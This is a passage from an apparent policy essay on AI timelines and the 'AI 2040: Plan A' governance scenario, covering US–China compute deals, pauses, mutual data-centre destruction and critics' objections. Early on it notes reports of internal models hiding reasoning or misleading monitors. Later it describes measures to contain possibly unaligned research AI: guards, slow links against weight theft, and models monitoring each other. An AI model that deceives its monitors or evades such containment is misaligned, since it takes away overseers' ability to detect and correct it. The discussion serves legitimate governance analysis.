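The calculation is crude because the acceleration may grow or stop, progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work, and some forecasters had already allowed for AI speeding up research. But the fastest lab largely determines when AGI arrives, so a steady pace at Google is only partly reassuring if Anthropic's has doubled. Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

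None of this shows how hard alignment is, but the reports that some internal models hide their reasoning or mislead their monitors are evidence against the easiest row, where today's methods would be enough. Faster AI research could also widen the gap between capability and safety, because success is often harder to define in alignment than on a benchmark.

The lower two cells of the first column therefore matter most for anyone who accepts METR's estimate and already had fairly short timelines. In one, the options are a moratorium and a national race, and in the other, a moratorium is the only option. A race would be harder to undo than a moratorium if alignment turned out to be at level 8 instead of level 5. For people who give more weight to Google DeepMind's October report and had longer timelines, regulation is still a reasonable main strategy unless they expect alignment to be hard.

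### How Plan A combines the strategies

Governments can combine these strategies or change them over time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a future in which governments use most of the strategies together. Its six authors, including the forecasters Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume that the American government makes good decisions while other countries act as they really would.

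In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before a race would have produced superintelligence. The whole world temporarily stops training new models. In the early 2030s, companies start again under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use it to work on alignment for several years. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

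| Part of the plan | How it would work | Strategy it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| US–China deal | Joint control of new chips; each country inspects the other's data centres | Enforcement body |
| Pause, then a capability limit | Training stops, then resumes at a pace both countries accept | Enforcement body, then rules for labs |
| Total research transparency | Labs publish their methods and give access to their models, but not the weights | Rules for labs; shared access |
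| Mutually assured compute destruction | Each country puts its new data centres where the other could seize them | Enforcement, by the two countries themselves |
| Citizen's dividend | Every American receives a payment linked to the growth of compute | Shared profits, within one country |
| Benefits for other countries | They get data centres, access to AI and part of the new wealth if they follow the rules | Shared access and profits |

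The plan has no joint project. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training their own models, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In the grid's terms, the plan begins with a moratorium and turns into cooperative development.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China owned 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and hid 1.5 percent of its share, it would have about 45,000 secret chips. If these were as fast as H100s, they could match the largest training run of 2026 in about 17 months.

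The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader found this hard to believe, since the deal starts only about a year before superintelligence and would let the hidden project read everyone else's research. If progress depended only on compute, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need 67 years to do one year's work. Published research would shorten that considerably, so the hidden project might need a decade, but this is far from guaranteed.

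**Publishing research but not weights.** Labs would have less reason to race for a discovery if they had to publish it immediately, as in Gan's model. Outsiders could also notice if a company trained its AI to obey one person. The proposal would keep weights private because criminals could remove the safeguards, and a hidden project could use a strong model to speed up its own research. In its default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI outperforms the best human experts.

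Critics worry that someone could publish a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. A defender of the plan replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale compute. That lowers the danger, but a government can't take back a published method, so transparency is one of the least reversible parts of the plan.

**Destroying the data centres.** China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese machines, but China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. This resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the two governments would arrange it in advance.

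The citizen's dividend would start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. For 340 million Americans, that is about $544 trillion a year, more than four times world output in 2026. The authors expect AI to make the economy grow by more than 100 percent in some years. If growth were much slower, the government could still pay a dividend, but not on that scale. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the dividend would go only to American citizens, and other countries would have to rely on what they negotiated.

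The plan allows for the possibility that the AI doing alignment research in the late 2030s will not be aligned. Guards would search everyone leaving the data centres, and the internet connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Models from different companies and countries would monitor each other and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan depends on stopping at the right level of capability. Stopping too late could be fatal, and the abilities that matter most are already getting harder to measure.

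Around 2040, once people are sure that the AI is aligned, governments would give it control over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while politicians continued to make ordinary policy. This step is the hardest to reverse and requires the most trust, but a government could adopt the earlier parts of the plan without it.

### Would a full halt be safer?

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with a full halt, which it calls Plan S. Its main argument against Plan S is that treaties end. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. If a halt collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume, perhaps with better chips and worse relations between the competing countries.

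The choice depends a lot on how stable the deal is. A deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years that Plan A needs, but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. A halt is more attractive if the deal is stable or if more capable AI would not help much with alignment. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and researchers can use stronger AI safely. Plan A's authors sympathise with Plan S but think even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within about ten years.

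Some critics would make the halt harder to reverse by destroying many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little while everyone else was using far more, could become decisive if nobody else had any. A third option would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips, which one supporter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Unlike Plan A, it would not require building enormous data centres.

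### What the critics say

Under Plan A, data centre construction would continue while the deal limited what companies could train in them. Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, calls these data centres "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, the resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed, especially if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept AI from improving explosively.

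The main proposed answer is to destroy the data centres. Larsen accepts that building them makes sense only if rapid scaling brings large benefits and both inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Another commentator replied that speed may not be the main source of risk, since researchers would know much more about alignment by then. That is reasonable if the deal lasts until the late 2030s, but not if it fails in its third year.

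*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, argues that the threat to destroy data centres is hard to rely on. Governments might disagree about when an AI project had become dangerous, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. And a government might hesitate to destroy machines that supported much of its own economy.

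The same review objects that the plan has no rules for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, the president and Xi argue and threaten each other by telephone, and Xi gives in. Forethought's project does have voting rules, though they are flawed. One of Plan A's authors answered that the arrangement would still be better than the present situation and invited better proposals. The plan does have a simple rule for the capability limit, which rises only when both countries agree. Applying the same rule to new training methods would be slow, but it would keep each discovery from causing a crisis.

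Inspectors who can see what data centres are doing could also read what people ask their AI. According to the review, the plan would reserve the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for strictly private use and another 100 million for partly private use, but leave 100 billion, about 99.9 percent of the compute, open to monitoring. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Governments should therefore write the larger share into the deal from the start, since they would have little reason to expand it later.

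China might not want a deal. The critic estimates that the United States leads by about eight months and doubts that China would accept such invasive inspections to avoid falling behind, especially since China leads in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. But neither country would want to stop if each believed it was winning.

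According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should give up much to delay it. Alexander accepts that the plan doesn't matter if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. In that case, the grid also points to ordinary regulation, and governments would have given up privacy and economic growth under the plan for nothing. They could lose less by preparing the inspections now and waiting for stronger evidence before stopping any training.

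The leading labs would probably resist because they would lose their secrets and their lead. The authors expect this and argue that nearly everyone else would benefit. They don't explain how to overcome the resistance because their scenario assumes a government willing to do so. Timewell reports that the authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, compared with 25 to 50 percent for Plan D, in which the race continues. One reader said the scenario leaves out the possibility that a president facing angry voters might take over the companies.

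Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the labs are not united against slowing down. But that statement calls for ways to set a common pace and does not ask labs to publish their methods. When METR finished its assessment, Anthropic removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors, and Plan A would require every lab to share much of that information.
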